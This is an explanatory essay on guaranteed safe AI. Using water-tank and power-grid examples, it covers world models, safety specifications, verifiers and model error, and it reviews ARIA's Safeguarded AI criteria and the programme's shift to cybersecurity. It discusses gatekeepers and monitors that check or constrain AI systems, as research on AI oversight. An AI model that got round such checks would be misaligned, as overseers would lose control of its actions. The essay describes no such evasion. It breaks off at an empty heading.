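# What makes a domain suitable for formal world models and safety guarantees

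## What a model-based safety guarantee asks of a domain

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for AI systems whose safety rests on a mathematical argument as well as on tests. The name comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 position paper by Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark, David Dalrymple and many others. Developers now test for unsafe behaviour and patch what they find, but they cannot test every input or setting that a system will later meet. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes something closer to the practice of civil engineers. Nora Ammann, a co-author, made this comparison in *Guaranteed Safe AI*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. She said that about a quarter of bridges in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, whereas an engineer today can put a very small number on the chance of collapse, provided that the load stays under a stated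 weight. That load limit is part of the guarantee, and most of the difficulty with AI systems lies in writing the equivalent condition.

The framework has three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's surroundings change, including in response to its outputs. A safety specification states formally, in the world model's variables, which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier is a procedure that shows, by proof or by a bound on probability, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

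### A water tank

Take a town's water tank that holds 100 cubic metres. Once an hour an AI system chooses how much water to pump in, anything from 0 to 20 cubic metres, and the town draws some out. The operator wants the tank never to overflow and always to keep 20 cubic metres in reserve for firefighting. Let V be the volume now, u the amount that the pump adds over the next hour and d the amount that the town draws. The world model is then one line:

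V(next) = V + u − d, where d is anything from 5 to 15.

The safety specification is that V lies between 20 and 100 at the end of every hour.

The verifier examines each proposal before it reaches the pump. If V is 90 and the AI system proposes to add 18, the volume an hour later could be anything from 93 to 103, so the verifier rejects the proposal. Adding 12 would leave between 87 and 97, which passes. The same arithmetic works for a standing rule. Suppose the AI system always adds 70 − V, which would bring the tank to 70 if nobody drew any water. After the town's draw, the volume is between 55 and 65. The system then adds 5 to 15 cubic metres, which the pump can supply, and the volume is in the same band again an hour later, so by induction the tank stays within its limits for ever.

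The proof for the water tank covers only draws of 5 to 15 cubic metres an hour. If a main bursts and takes 60 in an hour, the tank falls to 10 cubic metres, even though the proof contains no mistake. This is model error, which is any difference between what the world model allows and what the real system does. A guarantee of this kind is always conditional: if the world stays within the model, the outcome stays within the specification. The verifier can prove this conditional without showing that the world stays within the model.

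Verifiers also differ in how much they prove. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a co-author's defence of the framework, distinguishes three grades. The first is a yes-or-no proof, such as the tank's or a proof that two subsystems never run at the same time. The second is a sound bound, such as a proof that a temperature has at most a 1% chance of passing 15°C. The third and weakest shows only that an estimate would settle on a correct bound if the computation ran long enough, so stopping early may miss a way of failing.

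### Why a coarse model can be enough

The tank model treats the draw d as nondeterministic, which means that d may be any member of a stated set, with no probabilities attached. The proof must cover every member, so it needs no forecast of demand and no account of why people use water. An engineer could instead have fitted a probability distribution to past demand, but the guarantee would then have been only as good as the fit. The nondeterministic proof already covers a heatwave in which every household draws its maximum, hour after hour. A modeller can handle other human choices in the same way if somebody can state the set of possible choices.

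A model-based safety guarantee relies on a model that overapproximates the system, meaning that it allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more. If every behaviour the model allows is safe, every real behaviour is safe too. So a model may be vague as long as it leaves out nothing the real system can do. In the reply, the co-author describes this as a difference between accuracy and exactness. A model on which a temperature stays below 50 degrees can be entirely accurate without showing whether the temperature will be 12 or 49, and that is enough if the specification concerns only the limit of 50.

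This also answers part of a common worry, that a proof about the physical world would need complete data on the starting state. The tank model doesn't need such data, unlike a model that predicts one exact future. If the gauge can be off by 2 cubic metres in either direction, the top-up rule aims for 70 but reaches between 68 and 72, the next volume falls between 53 and 67, and the proof still holds. The reply calls for models that combine both kinds of uncertainty. For the tank, such a model might include a small known probability that the pump fails while letting demand take any value in its range.

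A vaguer model can cover more hazards, but it can also make the guarantee impossible to prove. Suppose the engineer doubts that the town's hourly draw stays between 5 and 15 and widens the range to run from 0 to 20. The top-up rule now keeps the volume between 50 and 70 and requires the pump to add 0 to 20, which is exactly what it can deliver, so the proof still holds. But if the engineer widens the range to run from 0 to 60 to include the burst main, the verifier can certify only the first hour, even if the tank starts full. The pump must stay off for that hour because the tank would overflow if the town drew nothing, so a draw of 60 leaves 40. In the second hour the pump can add its full 20, but another draw of 60 still empties the tank.

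The domain must have a model that covers everything the system might do and still rules out enough to certify some useful action. A model that allows any behavior is a sound overapproximation of every system, but it proves nothing. Certifying a useful action requires spare capacity in the physical system, such as a pump or tank large enough to handle the uncertainty in demand.

A simulator that predicts well may still fail to be an overapproximation. The reply cites Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned entirely in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest thing to model, but the engineers modelled it with three extra springs, well enough for the robot to beat most human players. The reply concedes that nobody certified a bound on the springs' error. An unmodelled bounce only loses the robot a point, but a safety proof does not cover any behaviour its model omits.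 *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a machine-learning review of 163 works, likewise concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not ensure safety, because errors in observation, memory or dynamics can lead to unsafe decisions.

### A scale of world models

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks ways of making a world model on a scale from Level 0 to Level 5, roughly by how much assurance they could support. The right-hand column below illustrates each level with the tank.

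| Level | World model | For the water tank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None stated; assumptions about the world sit in the training data | A controller that learned from old pump logs |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts the next volume |
| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by seeing whether it gives enough credence to models from human science | A learned system that proposes many accounts of demand and leakage, with the engineers' own equation as the test |
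| 3 | Probabilistic causal models, perhaps drafted with machine learning, that human experts audit in full | The balance equation and its demand range, which engineers check line by line |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws | A proof from conservation of mass and pipe hydraulics that the equation and range leave nothing out |
| 5 | No particular world; the guarantee covers all possible worlds | Only properties of the commands themselves, such as "never request more than 20" |

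The tank sits at about Level 3, and a person can write its model by hand. The paper claims only that such hand-made models suit environments that people know well or can control. A modeller who knows the tank well can find the true range of the draw, and an operator can instead enforce a range, for instance by fitting a valve that shuts when the outflow passes 20 cubic metres an hour. Much of industrial safety relies on control. Nobody has a trustworthy model of how people move near a factory robot, so the factory puts the robot behind a fence. Control can also create hazards. The valve protects the tank by cutting off the town's supply, and a specification that mentions only the tank does not cover that loss.

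There are fewer examples higher up the scale. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees among its research directions, from probabilistic causal models to sound abstractions of physical laws, but says they "remain challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to recent methods for learning world models with a measurable abstraction error, meaning how far the simplified model departs from what it simplifies. A verifier could use such a measurement, which the table-tennis simulator lacked. But the paper presents verifiable learned models as a goal, and an error measured under one set of conditions may not hold under others.

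### What a small model error costs over time

Model error never falls to zero, so the useful question is how much of it a guarantee can bear. The framework paper gives a simple formula. Suppose that at each step the model is wrong with probability at most e, where "wrong" means that the real system does something the model does not allow. Then

probability of no model error in n steps ≥ (1 − e)^n.

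The proof covers every run in which the model is never wrong, so the probability that the model is never wrong is a lower bound on the probability that the system stays safe. The true probability of staying safe may be higher, since many model errors are harmless. For example, if a slow leak raises the town's draw to 17 for an hour, the tank ends that hour at 53, which is outside the band in the proof but still well inside the limits.

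With hourly steps the bound works out as follows.

| Horizon | Steps (n) | e = 0.0001 | e = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 24 | 99.8% | 99.998% |
| One year | 8,760 | 42% | 99% |
| Ten years | 87,600 | 0.016% | 92% |

If a model goes wrong on average once in ten thousand hours, the probability of safety it can guarantee over a year of continuous operation is below 50%. Reducing the hourly error rate e by a factor of a hundred raises that probability to about 99%.

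The formula assumes that the chance of error at each step is at most e, given that the model has been right at every earlier step. Independence between steps would be enough for this, but it is not required. If the engineer knows only that each hour, taken by itself, has a chance of error of at most e, the safe bound must allow for the worst pattern of errors and drops to 1 − ne. For e = 0.0001 over a year, that is about 12%, compared with 42% from the formula.

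Real systems can break the assumption in several ways. Pumps wear, so an e from the first month may not hold in the twelfth. An AI system that searches for plans that look good in the model also tends to steer toward states where the model is too optimistic. Yu notes that errors can also persist through later updates to the model, in which case more data does not remove them.

Estimating e is harder, because no proof supplies it. Suppose the engineer can rely only on observation. If N independent hours pass without a model error, the usual statistical rule puts e below about 3/N with 95% confidence. To support e = 0.0001, she needs about 30,000 error-free hours, or three and a half years. To support e = 0.000001, she needs about three million, which would take more than three centuries with one tank. She could watch several hundred tanks for a year instead, if they really are alike. Or she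 could show that the outlet pipe is physically too narrow to pass more than 20 cubic metres in an hour. That argument takes an afternoon and is stronger evidence than the centuries of data. Very small values of e have to be justified mostly by arguments of this kind, and domains differ enormously in how many such arguments they allow.

### Has the problem only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing library Hypothesis, made the main objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). Even with a world model, a specification and a verifier, he said, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because someone must still show that the world model matches the world closely enough. He would rather spend the effort on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or would not.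 Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* makes a related argument from the state of physics, chemistry and biology.

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that the weights of even a small language model are far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. Unlike the objection about the world model, this one doesn't apply to the tank example, where the verifier checks a number between 0 and 20 and never examines weights. The check would be the same whether the number came from a neural network or a dice roll.

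*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the guarantees apply to a model and that no model is perfect. It argues that every strategy for making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world that could be false, and that in this one they are at least written down, so other people can audit them. A developer who trusts a test suite also has an implicit world model, in which deployment resembles the tests, but nobody can check it line by line because it isn't written down. The paper also proposes a monitor that compares incoming data with what the model allows and switches to a more conservative controller when they don't match.

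This answer is fair but limited. An explicit assumption is better than a hidden one because people can challenge it and a monitor can detect when it fails. But writing an assumption down does not make it more likely to be true. "Demand stays between 5 and 15" is clear and auditable, but it is false on the day a water main bursts. The reply acknowledges that the systems whose verified properties people rely on today are simpler than the ones the framework is meant for, and that they take a lot of labour to build. Its author expects AI tools to speed up the modelling, but accepts that people can reasonably disagree about how much and how soon.

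Both sides can be right, about different domains. In the tank example, moving the problem into the world model is progress because it replaces "is this AI system safe?" with "can this pipe pass more than 20 cubic metres an hour?", which a plumber can answer. Hatfield-Dodds gives an example where the same move makes the problem harder. He describes a proposal by Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that machines which synthesise DNA should have to prove each sequence safe for humans. The world model behind such a proof would have to contain the effects of arbitrary DNA on the human body, which he estimates would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. An advocate who wants to show that the method works must therefore first find a domain where the question about the world model is easier than the original one. ARIA, a British research funding agency, has published criteria for choosing such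 a domain.

### A task, a specification and a time horizon

A sector such as energy or medicine is too broad to be called suitable or unsuitable as a whole, because it contains tasks that have almost nothing in common for a modeller. Ben Goldhaber, another co-author of the framework paper, gave power infrastructure as his example in the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, but he specified guarantees for "a specific narrow area".

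Two tasks on the same power grid can differ in how well they suit a safety guarantee. In the first, an AI system adjusts equipment on a feeder, the line that carries electricity from a substation to a few streets, and the specification is that voltage stays within its legal limits for the next five minutes. Circuit laws connect the voltages to the loads, the equipment has a handful of settings, and even a careless guess at how far demand can swing in five minutes gives a usable range. In the second, an AI system plans the region's grid for ten years so that supply always meets demand. The circuit laws still hold, but most of the uncertainty now comes from fuel prices, planning permission, the number of people who buy electric cars, and what rival investors build once they have read the plan. A realistic range for each of these is so wide that the verifier can certify almost nothing.

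The specification matters as much as the task. If the feeder and the five minutes stay the same but the requirement changes from "voltage stays within limits" to "no customer comes to harm", the world model must also include the medical equipment in people's homes. A narrower specification can likewise make a proof easier. A DNA synthesiser cannot prove that a sequence is safe for humans, but it could prove that it never builds a sequence matching an entry on a fixed list, which requires comparing strings but no biology. That proof is easy, but it covers less of the original concern, since a dangerous sequence may not be on the list. Developers looking for a suitable domain will always have some temptation to choose specifications like this.

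The table of percentages shows how the length of the time horizon affects a guarantee. The framework paper suggests deploying the AI system for a limited period, then shutting it down or switching it to a safe mode unless someone has verified it afresh by the end. Shorter periods are easier to verify but leave less time to finish the next verification. The scheme also works only if the system can stop safely, which is more plausible for a pump than for an aircraft in flight.

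Suitability is therefore a property of the task, the specification and the horizon together, and five features make it more likely. The first is known laws or accounting identities, such as the tank's balance equation, which hold by physics or by definition, so the model relies less on relations fitted to past data. The second is measurable state, which means that sensors can report, in time and with a known error, enough to predict what the system can do next. The third is bounded actions, which means that the AI system can affect its surroundings only within limits that the modeller can state and the operator can enforce. The fourth is an existing simulator, provided engineers have already compared it with the real system and know where it goes wrong. The fifth is little strategic human behaviour, which means that few people will work out the AI system's rule and change what they do to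 gain from it.

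## The published criteria for choosing a first domain

The criteria come from ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals published in August 2024. It is part of a £59 million programme of the same name, which David Dalrymple launched and at first directed. ARIA wanted to build what it calls a gatekeeper, an AI system that uses a world model and a safety specification to check what other AI systems propose to do. The call invited teams to test this on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls or advises a physical or operational process. ARIA hoped that an operator would have such a system in practical use by 2028. It also wanted to rebut the view that safety guarantees add nothing to the economic value of ordinary AI, so some of its criteria concern money and adoption.

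ARIA listed seven criteria and expected a domain suitable for a demonstration within four years to meet all of them.

### Criteria about modelling

"Known in principle" means that the main difficulty must not be an unsolved scientific problem. ARIA's two signs of such a problem are that scientists have no solid consensus on a substantial part of the predictive model, or that they cannot observe the phenomenon in enough detail. ARIA accepts difficulties of the kind "there's just a lot of moving parts" and, more reluctantly, models that are slow to compute. A network of five hundred water tanks would therefore qualify, because every tank obeys the same balance equation and the only difficulty is their number. If the specification were about algae in a single lake, and nobody knew what makes them bloom, the lake would not qualify.

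"Predictable in principle" means that the domain is "not swamped by sensitivity to initial conditions". In some systems, a tiny difference in the starting state grows until it decides the outcome. In the water tank, the error stays the same size, so if the gauge is wrong by 2 cubic metres now, the balance equation's prediction for an hour's time is also wrong by 2. If the error doubled every hour instead, it would reach 128 cubic metres by the sixth hour, which is more than the tank holds. The word "swamped" leaves room for judgement, since whether a domain qualifies depends on how far ahead the operator has to look.

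Applicants could meet the "absence of bias" criterion by having data free of systemic bias, by having no reason to expect large language models to introduce bias, or by having a plan to stop the model from encoding it. Language models are relevant because ARIA expected AI tools to help draft the world models. Data can be biased even without them. A hospital's records show whom it treated, not everyone who needed treatment, so a triage model fitted to those records may understate the needs of patients the hospital turned away. More records of the same kind would not correct this error.

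The remaining criterion in this group, "scalability", means that the domain offers what ARIA calls a curriculum, a series of problems of the same type that runs from simple to complex. A team could start with one tank, then connect two, then model a whole town. The small cases show where a modelling method breaks down before anyone relies on it. But a proof for one tank doesn't carry over to two, because two pumps may draw on the same main and reduce each other's supply. A domain with a good curriculum can therefore still lack a good world model at the scale where it would be used.

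### Criteria about value

"Need for high trust" means that AI is currently too unreliable to use in the domain, because the work is safety-critical or mission-critical. "Large-scale relevance" means that successful deployment would be worth billions of pounds. The water tank fails both tests because a float switch and a timer already do the job tolerably well, and nobody would pay much for an improvement.

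These two criteria are unrelated to the quality of a world model, and they may favour domains that are hard to model. Engineers have often already automated the systems they understand completely with conventional methods, which leaves less for an AI system to improve. The most valuable opportunities tend to be where conventional control has worked poorly.

The "existing baseline" criterion belongs to both groups. People must already have some way of handling large instances of the problem, however approximate or costly, so that a team can compare its new predictor or controller with it. The comparison shows whether the new system is worth having, and modellers can use an existing predictor as a starting point. ARIA does not require that anyone has checked the existing method against real outcomes, so an experienced dispatcher's rule of thumb would count.

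The table below sets the criteria against the five features.

| Feature | Nearest ARIA criterion | What the criterion leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Known laws or accounting identities | Known in principle | Whether the scientific consensus concerns laws or only relations fitted to data |
| Measurable state | Known in principle; predictable in principle | Whether sensors report in time and with a known error |
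| Bounded actions | None | Whether the operator can state and enforce limits on what the AI system does |
| Existing simulator | Existing baseline | Whether engineers know where the simulator goes wrong |
| Little strategic human behaviour | None | Whether people will change what they do once they learn the rule |

### The two missing criteria

ARIA had a plausible reason to leave out bounded actions. The gatekeeper limits what the AI system can do, so the design could provide the bound even if the domain does not. This works if there is something safe to do when the gatekeeper rejects a proposal. ARIA's list of candidate domains includes both the real-time dispatch of electricity and the long-term planning of transmission lines. A grid operator who rejects a dispatch instruction can use the existing method for the next few minutes. But if a planner rejects every proposal for a new line,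 the old network stays in place while demand grows, and a line built in the wrong place stays there for decades. The seven criteria do not distinguish between these two tasks, although a guarantee is far more practical for dispatch.

The omission of strategic behaviour is harder to defend. Construction scheduling, for example, is also on ARIA's list. Builders have records of how long each job takes, and their existing scheduling software would serve as a baseline. Suppose an AI system starts to award work to the subcontractors who promise to finish soonest, and they learn to promise less time than they need. The old records then no longer describe the estimates that the system receives. A strict reviewer could reject the proposal under "known in principle", on the ground that there is no agreed model of how subcontractors respond. But nothing in the wording of that criterion would lead a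 reviewer to consider how people react to the AI system itself.

A team could therefore satisfy all seven criteria with a good model of the domain as it was before the AI system was introduced, but the framework requires more of a world model.

### ARIA's candidates against ARIA's criteria

ARIA named twenty areas that it was "currently exploring", many of them divided into tasks. Water systems and industrial processes seem to fit the modelling criteria well, but three other areas are hard to reconcile with them.

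Weather is so sensitive to initial conditions that small errors in today's measurements swamp a forecast for a particular afternoon next month, though not one for tomorrow. ARIA lists "climate and weather prediction", especially under various interventions, without giving a forecast horizon, so the entry could pass or fail. Climate averages depend much less on the exact starting state, but predicting them under an intervention requires an agreed account of how the climate would respond, so "known in principle" also matters here. None of the seven criteria covers a further difficulty, which is that a gatekeeper permits or refuses actions, so it can't assess a forecast until someone specifies what decision the forecast will inform.

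Epidemiology shows both signs of an unsolved problem. Health authorities do not see most of the contacts through which an infection spreads, and many infected people never take a test. ARIA proposed to draw on diverse sources, including metagenomics, the sequencing of all the genetic material in a sample such as sewage. That may help, but the need for it suggests direct measurement is inadequate. The entry also covers non-infectious diseases and intervention scenarios, and to model an intervention, the modeller must know how people will behave under a new rule. A narrower task, such as forecasting next week's demand for hospital beds from this week's admissions, would be much more likely to succeed.

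The third doubtful entry is R&D planning, which in ARIA's list runs from short-term project management to long-term portfolio planning. A laboratory can model next month's staff and equipment bookings quite well, but the return on a twenty-year research portfolio depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet. ARIA's criteria exclude domains whose main difficulty is an unsolved scientific problem, and a research portfolio consists of such problems.

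ARIA did not endorse weather prediction as a first domain by listing it. The call left the final choice of domains to the review of proposals, and the pilot projects were meant to test whether each domain was suitable. ARIA had about ten small grants to give, so it made sense to include a wide range of domains.

It is less clear whether reviewers applied the seven modelling criteria. The same call lists six other criteria for judging proposals, including originality, clear planning, the team's motivation and benefit to the UK. One of the six requires a project to be feasible and have a strong scientific rationale. A reviewer could have considered the modelling criteria under that requirement, but the published procedure did not require this. ARIA also expected proposals to be stronger on some review criteria than on others.

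ARIA funded nine teams, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*. Two Oxford teams worked on business processes and on coordinating devices such as electric cars and heat pumps on the power grid. Another team studied pharmaceutical supply chains, and Mind Foundry, an AI company, worked with the engineering firm WSP on ageing infrastructure. None of these four took on weather, epidemics or research portfolios, which fits ARIA's likely reply, though four teams out of nine is thin evidence. Ageing bridges and buildings have no entry of their own on the 2024 list, so applicants evidently did not limit themselves to its entries.

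### The change of direction

ARIA had planned the applications work in two phases. In Phase 1, with £5.4 million, the pilot teams would write models and specifications by hand, gather data and simulators, and find out what customers needed, all by the end of March 2026. In Phase 2, two to four teams would receive a little over £8 million to build a proof of concept and then a product. ARIA also offered a single £18 million grant to an organisation that would develop the machine learning for the gatekeeper.

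ARIA cancelled the machine-learning grant first. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an ARIA interview dated 28 November, Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought that many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway, and that ARIA would more likely than not have found no team worth choosing. The agency moved the £18 million into its tools for writing and checking formal models. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration changed from a physical control system to a formally verified firewall, which would protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

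ARIA then announced on its *Safeguarded AI* programme page that it would drop the Phase 2 call for cyber-physical applications and concentrate on cybersecurity. The pilots would run to their scheduled end, and a few that made exceptional progress might receive extensions.

ARIA gave several reasons. AI systems were improving faster than it had projected, which made cyber defence more urgent and left less time to have an effect. Dalrymple added that "feedback loops in information technology are much faster". The programme had also meant to show that developers could offer powerful AI through a gatekeeper instead of a general chat interface. ARIA believed events had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote in the programme's new thesis of May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had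 also become less likely.

ARIA's reasons for the change concern urgency, the speed of learning and what other developers are likely to do. They do not include a finding that physical domains are intractable. The agency also announced the change while the pilots were still running, so it cannot have relied on their final results. Its remark about feedback does point to a real handicap of physical domains. An engineer can rerun a program in seconds, but checking a model of a reservoir through the seasons against a real reservoir takes a year. Validating physical models is therefore slower and more expensive, but not impossible. The change also removed the demonstrations that might have shown physical domains to be tractable, so whether they are tractable is about as uncertain as it was in 2024.

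ARIA's 2024 call had already described verified software as "highly suitable" for a simplified gatekeeper, with a world model implicit in the specification. ARIA left it out because AI researchers already thought it possible and valuable, and the agency's mission is to change what people think is possible. The first list of candidates therefore omitted one of the easiest domains to model, so it was not a ranking by ease of modelling.

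### Scope and scale

The 2024 criteria sort domains into suitable and unsuitable. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* instead describes a frontier that the programme aims to push along two axes, scope and scale. Scope is the kind of system that people can model and verify. It widens from discrete systems to continuous ones, and from deterministic models to probabilistic ones and then to imprecise probabilities, which allow a range of values where the modeller cannot justify a single number. It also widens from pure software to systems that depend on hardware, physical dynamics and learned components. Scale is how close the verified product comes to real use, from toy examples through components and subsystems to products that survive maintenance, integration and attack.

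The water tank has fairly wide scope, since its volume is continuous and its demand nondeterministic, but as a toy example it has almost no scale. Ammann's main precedent, HACMS, has narrower scope but much larger scale. In that programme, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, engineers put formally verified software into real vehicles, including a manned helicopter, and the software withstood sustained attacks by professional testers. Ammann's programme builds on that kind of success by focusing first on cybersecurity. Ammann expects it to move later to energy, transport, supply chains and other cyber-physical domains, as the tools improve.

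This is more realistic than a checklist because it allows a domain to become suitable over time. Scope in this sense, though, depends mostly on what a formal language can express. A richer language lets a modeller describe an epidemic with all its uncertainties, but the model may still omit ways the real epidemic could behave, so scope can grow without any reduction in model error.

Ammann comes close to acknowledging this for the sciences. She separates climate and weather, epidemiology, ecology and macroeconomics from the control applications, as fields with mixed evidence and uncertain causal structure. The aim in these fields is to build models that people can audit and combine, rather than "certified autonomy", and this may require "shifting the verification target from correctness to consistency". She defines neither word, but a natural reading is that the parts of a consistent model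 agree with one another and with the stated evidence. In a consistent epidemic model, the susceptible, infected and recovered add up to the whole population, and every component uses the same vaccination rate. Such checks catch mistakes, but they cannot support a safety guarantee by themselves, because a model can be consistent and still be wrong about the world, as the tank model is when a main bursts.

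The programme thus still considers weather and epidemiology, two of the doubtful candidates of 2024, but makes a weaker claim for them. R&D planning is less settled. In her main text, Ammann groups it with energy and medical devices as a domain where verified products could support decisions, automation or control, but in her appendix she lists it under scientific and public-interest modelling.

ARIA originally wanted domains worth billions of pounds in total. Ammann wants hundreds of millions a year once deployment is mature, which is a broadly similar requirement because it adds up to billions within a decade or so.

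### The criteria for cybersecurity

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for cybersecurity projects, set out new criteria in May 2026. A suitable target is a software component whose correctness would greatly reduce risk across many systems, for example because it guards the boundary between a trusted network and the internet. The team must be able to state a meaningful security specification and produce proofs that a machine can check. It must also state its assumptions, including those about what an attacker can do. The target should grow more ambitious as AI tools improve, ideally along a "tractability ladder" of steps that are each useful in themselves.

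Large-scale relevance and scalability remain here under other names. "Known in principle" and "predictable in principle" are missing, presumably because programmers write the rules that software follows rather than having to discover them. The most useful addition is a direct search for errors in the assumptions. In each eight-week cycle, the builders work for six weeks, and then an independent team spends a week trying to break the result. The 2024 criteria required a baseline for comparison but no similar test.

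The 2024 list does not include strategic behaviour, which is central to cybersecurity because the people involved are attackers. ARIA limits its claim to attacks that consist of "sending bits through wires", and argues that the ways in for such attacks are "bounded and, in principle, fully characterisable". In a footnote, it excludes attackers who trick staff, exploit badly configured systems, tamper with suppliers or measure physical signals from the hardware. ARIA quotes an estimate that the attacks it does consider account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks worldwide, so even a flawless guarantee of this kind would leave more than half of that cost unaddressed.

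By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, and the next application deadline was at the end of that month. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, and Ammann has left open whether there will be another call for applications in other domains before then.

For the physical domains, the most relevant evidence would be the nine pilot teams' conclusions, since ARIA had asked each team to establish whether its domain was suitable. ARIA's programme page features one of the projects, a supply-chain project led by the start-up HASH. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the biopharmaceutical industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and, in ARIA's words, "identified and validated the most promising applications". That phrase refers to validating a choice of applications, whereas validating a world model would mean comparing its predictions with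 real shipments and stocks. ARIA's summary gives neither a measured model error nor a proved guarantee.

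## Physical laws and accounting identities

A verifier treats every equation in a world model as true, so anyone relying on its proof needs to know which equations could be false. Conservation laws and accounting identities always hold. Well-tested physical laws hold within a known range. Empirical relations fitted to data can fail outside the conditions in which the data were collected. The electricity supply to a single street involves all three kinds of equation.

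### Three kinds of equation on one street

Suppose a cable carries electricity from a substation to a junction box, where it splits into branches that serve houses. The substation supplies 240 volts, and the specification is that the voltage at the junction box never falls below 216 volts, close to the legal minimum in Britain.

By Kirchhoff's current law, as much current flows out of a junction box as flows in. If 200 amps arrive and two of the three outgoing branches carry 90 and 60, the third carries 50. The law follows from the conservation of electric charge, so it holds at any temperature and whatever customers are doing. A modeller can still misapply it by leaving out a branch, such as a fault that leaks current into the ground.

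By Ohm's law, the voltage lost along the cable equals the current multiplied by the cable's resistance. (This example leaves out the magnetic effects of alternating current.) With a resistance of 0.05 ohms, 200 amps lose 10 volts. The metal's resistance rises by about 0.4% per degree, so if the cable warms from 20°C to 70°C, its resistance rises to 0.06 ohms and the loss to 12 volts. Engineers know this effect well enough to state a temperature range and use the highest resistance in it. At 0.06 ohms, the voltage at the junction box stays at 216 or above as long as the current does not exceed 400 amps.

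No physical law determines how many heaters people switch on. The network company could fit an empirical equation to data from past winters, say 100 amps at 15°C outside and 8 amps more for every degree colder. That gives 260 amps on a −5°C night, well below the limit. If the households then replaced their gas boilers with electric heat pumps, each degree might add 20 amps, and demand on the same night would reach 500 amps and pull the voltage down to 210 volts. The equation held only while people heated their homes with gas, but it has no term for how homes are heated.

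Physical laws also contain fitted numbers, such as the cable's measured resistance. Even physicists' core theory of particles and gravity has about 26 masses, coupling strengths and other parameters, according to the review *Quantum General Relativity and Effective Field Theory* (2022). But physicists know where the core theory applies. They treat it as an effective field theory, which Holstein's *Introduction to Effective Field Theory* describes as a consistent quantum theory that is valid in a limited range of energies. The physicist Sean Carroll argues in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021) that each such theory specifies its own domain, so physicists who have tested it there can expect it to stay accurate there. The equation for customers' load doesn't specify the conditions under which it holds.

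A modeller who knows the conditions under which a law holds can write them into the safety specification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes this for fundamental physics, with a specification that also requires the system to stay within the conditions in which the theory is accurate. For the cable, the extra requirement is a temperature of at most 70°C, which a sensor can monitor. A modeller could do the same for the load equation only after working out everything it depends on.

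### From flows to a stock

Conservation laws are especially useful when the specification concerns a stock, meaning an amount that builds up or runs down. Take a factory tank with a capacity of 10 cubic metres that now contains 6. A pump adds at most 1.0 cubic metre a minute and a drain removes at least 0.6. After t minutes, the volume V satisfies

V(t) ≤ 6 + (1.0 − 0.6)t = 6 + 0.4t.

The right-hand side reaches 10 when t is 10, so the tank cannot overflow for ten minutes, however the flows vary within their bounds.

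Now suppose a worn valve, unknown to the modeller, lets in another 0.2 cubic metres a minute from a neighbouring tank. The volume can then rise by 0.6 cubic metres a minute, and the tank may overflow after about 6.7 minutes. Water is still conserved and the arithmetic in the proof is still correct, but the model omits a flow. An identity turns bounds on flows into a bound on a stock, but the bounds and a complete list of flows have to come from elsewhere.

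The guaranteed time is the spare room divided by the greatest possible net inflow. The table applies this to three sets of bounds for the same tank.

| Bounds in the model | Guaranteed time | True time with an unlisted inflow of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Inflow at most 1.0, outflow at least 0.9 | 40 minutes | 13.3 minutes |
| Inflow at most 1.0, outflow at least 0.6 | 10 minutes | 6.7 minutes |
| Inflow at most 1.0, outflow possibly zero | 4 minutes | 3.3 minutes |

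The unlisted inflow shortens the longest guarantee by two thirds and the shortest by a sixth. When large inflows and outflows nearly cancel, the guaranteed safe period is long, but even a small omitted flow can be larger than the difference between them.

The bounds also differ in how well an engineer can justify them. A narrow pipe or a small pump caps the inflow, but a minimum outflow depends on the drain continuing to work. If the tank drains by gravity through a hole, conservation of energy gives the ideal speed of the water as √(2gh), where h is the depth of water above the hole and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The measured flow through a sharp-edged hole is only about 60% of that speed multiplied by the hole's area, and the area shrinks if limescale builds up. The outflow bound therefore depends on an empirical coefficient and an assumption about maintenance as well as on physical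 law. The four-minute guarantee needs neither the coefficient nor the assumption because it doesn't rely on the drain.

An identity must also use the right quantity. Mass is conserved but volume is not, and water expands by nearly 3% between 20°C and 80°C. A tank that holds 9.8 cubic metres of cold water would therefore overflow when heated, even with every pipe shut. The volume equation is safe for a tank at a steady temperature, but a modeller who adds a heater needs to use mass instead.

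An operator can use the same identity to look for missing flows. If the meters show exactly 1.0 cubic metres a minute coming in and 0.6 going out, the tank should hold 8 cubic metres after five minutes. If the gauge shows 9, something has added an extra 0.2 a minute, or one of the instruments is wrong. The operator can't tell which from the equation alone, and two missing flows that cancel out would leave no discrepancy. Still, the check can show that the model is wrong before the tank fails. Warehouse stock records allow a similar check, with practical difficulties of their own.

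### Identities and behaviour in economics

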